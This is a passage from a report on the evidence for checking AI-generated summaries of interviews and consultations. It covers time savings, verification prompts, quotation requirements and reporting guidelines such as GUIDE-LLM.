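Interview summaries are harder to check, since finding the evidence for one claim may mean searching several long transcripts. *What can we learn from running qualitative analysis 129 times* reports that proper checking felt like more work than starting from scratch. Ronaghi and colleagues did save time. Two of their researchers each wrote one comparison of the health centres by hand and another, on a similar subject, while referring to a model's output. Using the output cut one researcher's time by 30% and the other's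 by 55%. But the model was organising summaries that the research teams had written themselves, so they already knew much of the material.

Their work on the transcripts shows how quickly the amount of checking grows. The model produced about 30 statements for each of 19 codes at each of 12 centres, or roughly 6,800 in all. Tracing every statement would take about 340 hours at three minutes each. That is far less than the 93 working weeks they estimated for coding by hand, but few teams could spare that much time. They used the statements mainly to find relevant quotations and often returned to the transcripts for context.

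Less checking is reasonable when nobody will act on the summary directly. The 11 policy researchers who tried an early version of the tool by Liu and colleagues saw its output as a quick, rough input to their research. A mistake at that stage may waste an afternoon, but a mistake in an asylum summary could affect whether someone can stay in the country.

### Which improvements have measured effects?

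The most direct way to improve a summary is to have a model check it before a person does. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye, 2026) tested this on 82 interviews about privacy at work. After Llama 3.1 8B had listed themes, quotations and counts, the researchers used further prompts to make it compare them with the transcript and delete anything unsupported. In interviews with people who knew little about privacy, the share of unsupported statements fell from 22% to 9%, and the F1 score for finding themes rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

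There are two reasons to treat these figures cautiously. First, the answer key for the F1 score came partly from the same model's corrected output, which may explain why the model scored slightly higher than the human reference (0.80). Second, Adeseye's team tested 11 versions of the model, compressed by different amounts, and in all 11 the rate of unsupported statements was exactly 20 percentage points higher for non-experts than for experts before the extra checks and exactly 8 points higher afterwards. Separate measurements rarely match so exactly, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

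Evidence for the other improvements is uneven:

| Improvement | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Searching for better quotations to support each claim | Claude Opus 5's fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1% (clinical guidelines) |
| Staged analysis | Claude Sonnet 4's score for mid-debate speakers rose from 0.17 to 0.26 (parliamentary debates) |
| Three models voting | F1 rose by 8 to 10 points out of 100 (values in interviews) |
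| People editing themes before the model labels answers | None isolated |
| Respondents correcting the summary | None found |

Requiring exact quotations makes a summary easier to check. Yu's team tried their first prompt on 20 comments and couldn't verify the quotations because the prompt let the models paraphrase. They changed it to require two exact quotations per theme. Two researchers then checked the results, and the team excluded any quotation they couldn't find, but they don't report how many they excluded. Ronaghi's team found that requiring a quotation for every statement reduced invented content, but they don't report by how much. Zhang's team told models that the quotations had to support every point in a claim. This helped most of the models, but many claims still lacked full support.

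Links from claims to source passages save checkers time, and the asylum caseworkers who had none complained. It is less certain whether links help ordinary readers catch more errors. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers often took the mere presence of a citation as proof, so a link could make a false claim more convincing to readers who don't open it.

People can also improve an analysis before the model completes it. For *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts*, researchers analysed two of five focus groups themselves, found that the model had extracted largely the same information, and then used the model on the other three. Editing the themes first, as Consult's users do, may make the analysis better or worse. The benefits evaluation didn't compare the edited list with an unedited one, and reviewers in the Scottish test wished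 they had edited their list less.

Respondents are the best judges of whether a summary reflects what they meant. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes letting people contest how a government's AI summary represents them. According to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to…?* (2026), a product called Dembrane already records small-group discussions and can produce an analysis while the participants are still in the room to challenge it. The post includes no measurements of how much their corrections help. The most confident people might do most of the correcting, and nobody can correct the summary on behalf of those who never took part. Researchers could test whether corrections help by letting a random half of the groups correct their summaries, then asking every participant privately how well the final version represents them.

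### What reporting guidelines ask for

Readers can't judge any of this unless the report explains how the analysts used and checked the model. In *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025 and found that 61% gave their prompts in full or in part, while 75% gave no model settings. According to the abstract, 97% of the studies used human verification, but the detailed results describe the same share as addressing the need for manual review, which a study can do without carrying one out.

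| Guideline | Covers | Status | Checking the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| COREQ | Interviews and focus groups | In use since 2007 | Nothing specific to language models |
| GUIDE-LLM | Behavioural and social science | Published in 2026 | Who checked it, and how they chose what to check |
| COREQ+LLM | Qualitative research | Still in development in 2026 | Validation is one of the planned topics |

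GUIDE-LLM is the most useful of the three at present. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, polled 68 experts and then 80, and kept the 14 items that more than two-thirds supported. In the full checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, researchers are asked to report the exact model version, the prompts, the number of runs and the amount of human oversight. They are also asked to say whether reviewers examined all the output, a random sample, or extra cases where mistakes would be rare or serious.

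Researchers can complete the checklist and still produce a poor summary, because "No" is an acceptable answer to the question about human validation. The checklist's examples of what reviewers might examine include accuracy and invented content, but not omissions. The item on possible bias against particular groups is optional, although errors that differ between groups can reverse a comparison.

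*COREQ+LLM* describes a planned extension of COREQ that would fit interview research more closely. Its developers are consulting 141 experts, and the planned topics include how researchers refine prompts, validate results and reduce bias. For reflexive research, Braun and Clarke published separate guidelines in 2024. Jowsey and colleagues explain that qualitative researchers generally aim to be open about their methods and their own influence on the results, since they don't expect another team to reproduce the findings. Running a model again can therefore test the software, but it doesn't show that an interpretation is good.

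These guidelines are for researchers, but a company or council could put the essentials in a short note. The library's note might give the model version, the date and the prompt, followed by: "We traced all 120 claims and corrected those the answers didn't support. We added a transport problem that 11 people raised and the model missed. Other points made by only a few people may be missing."
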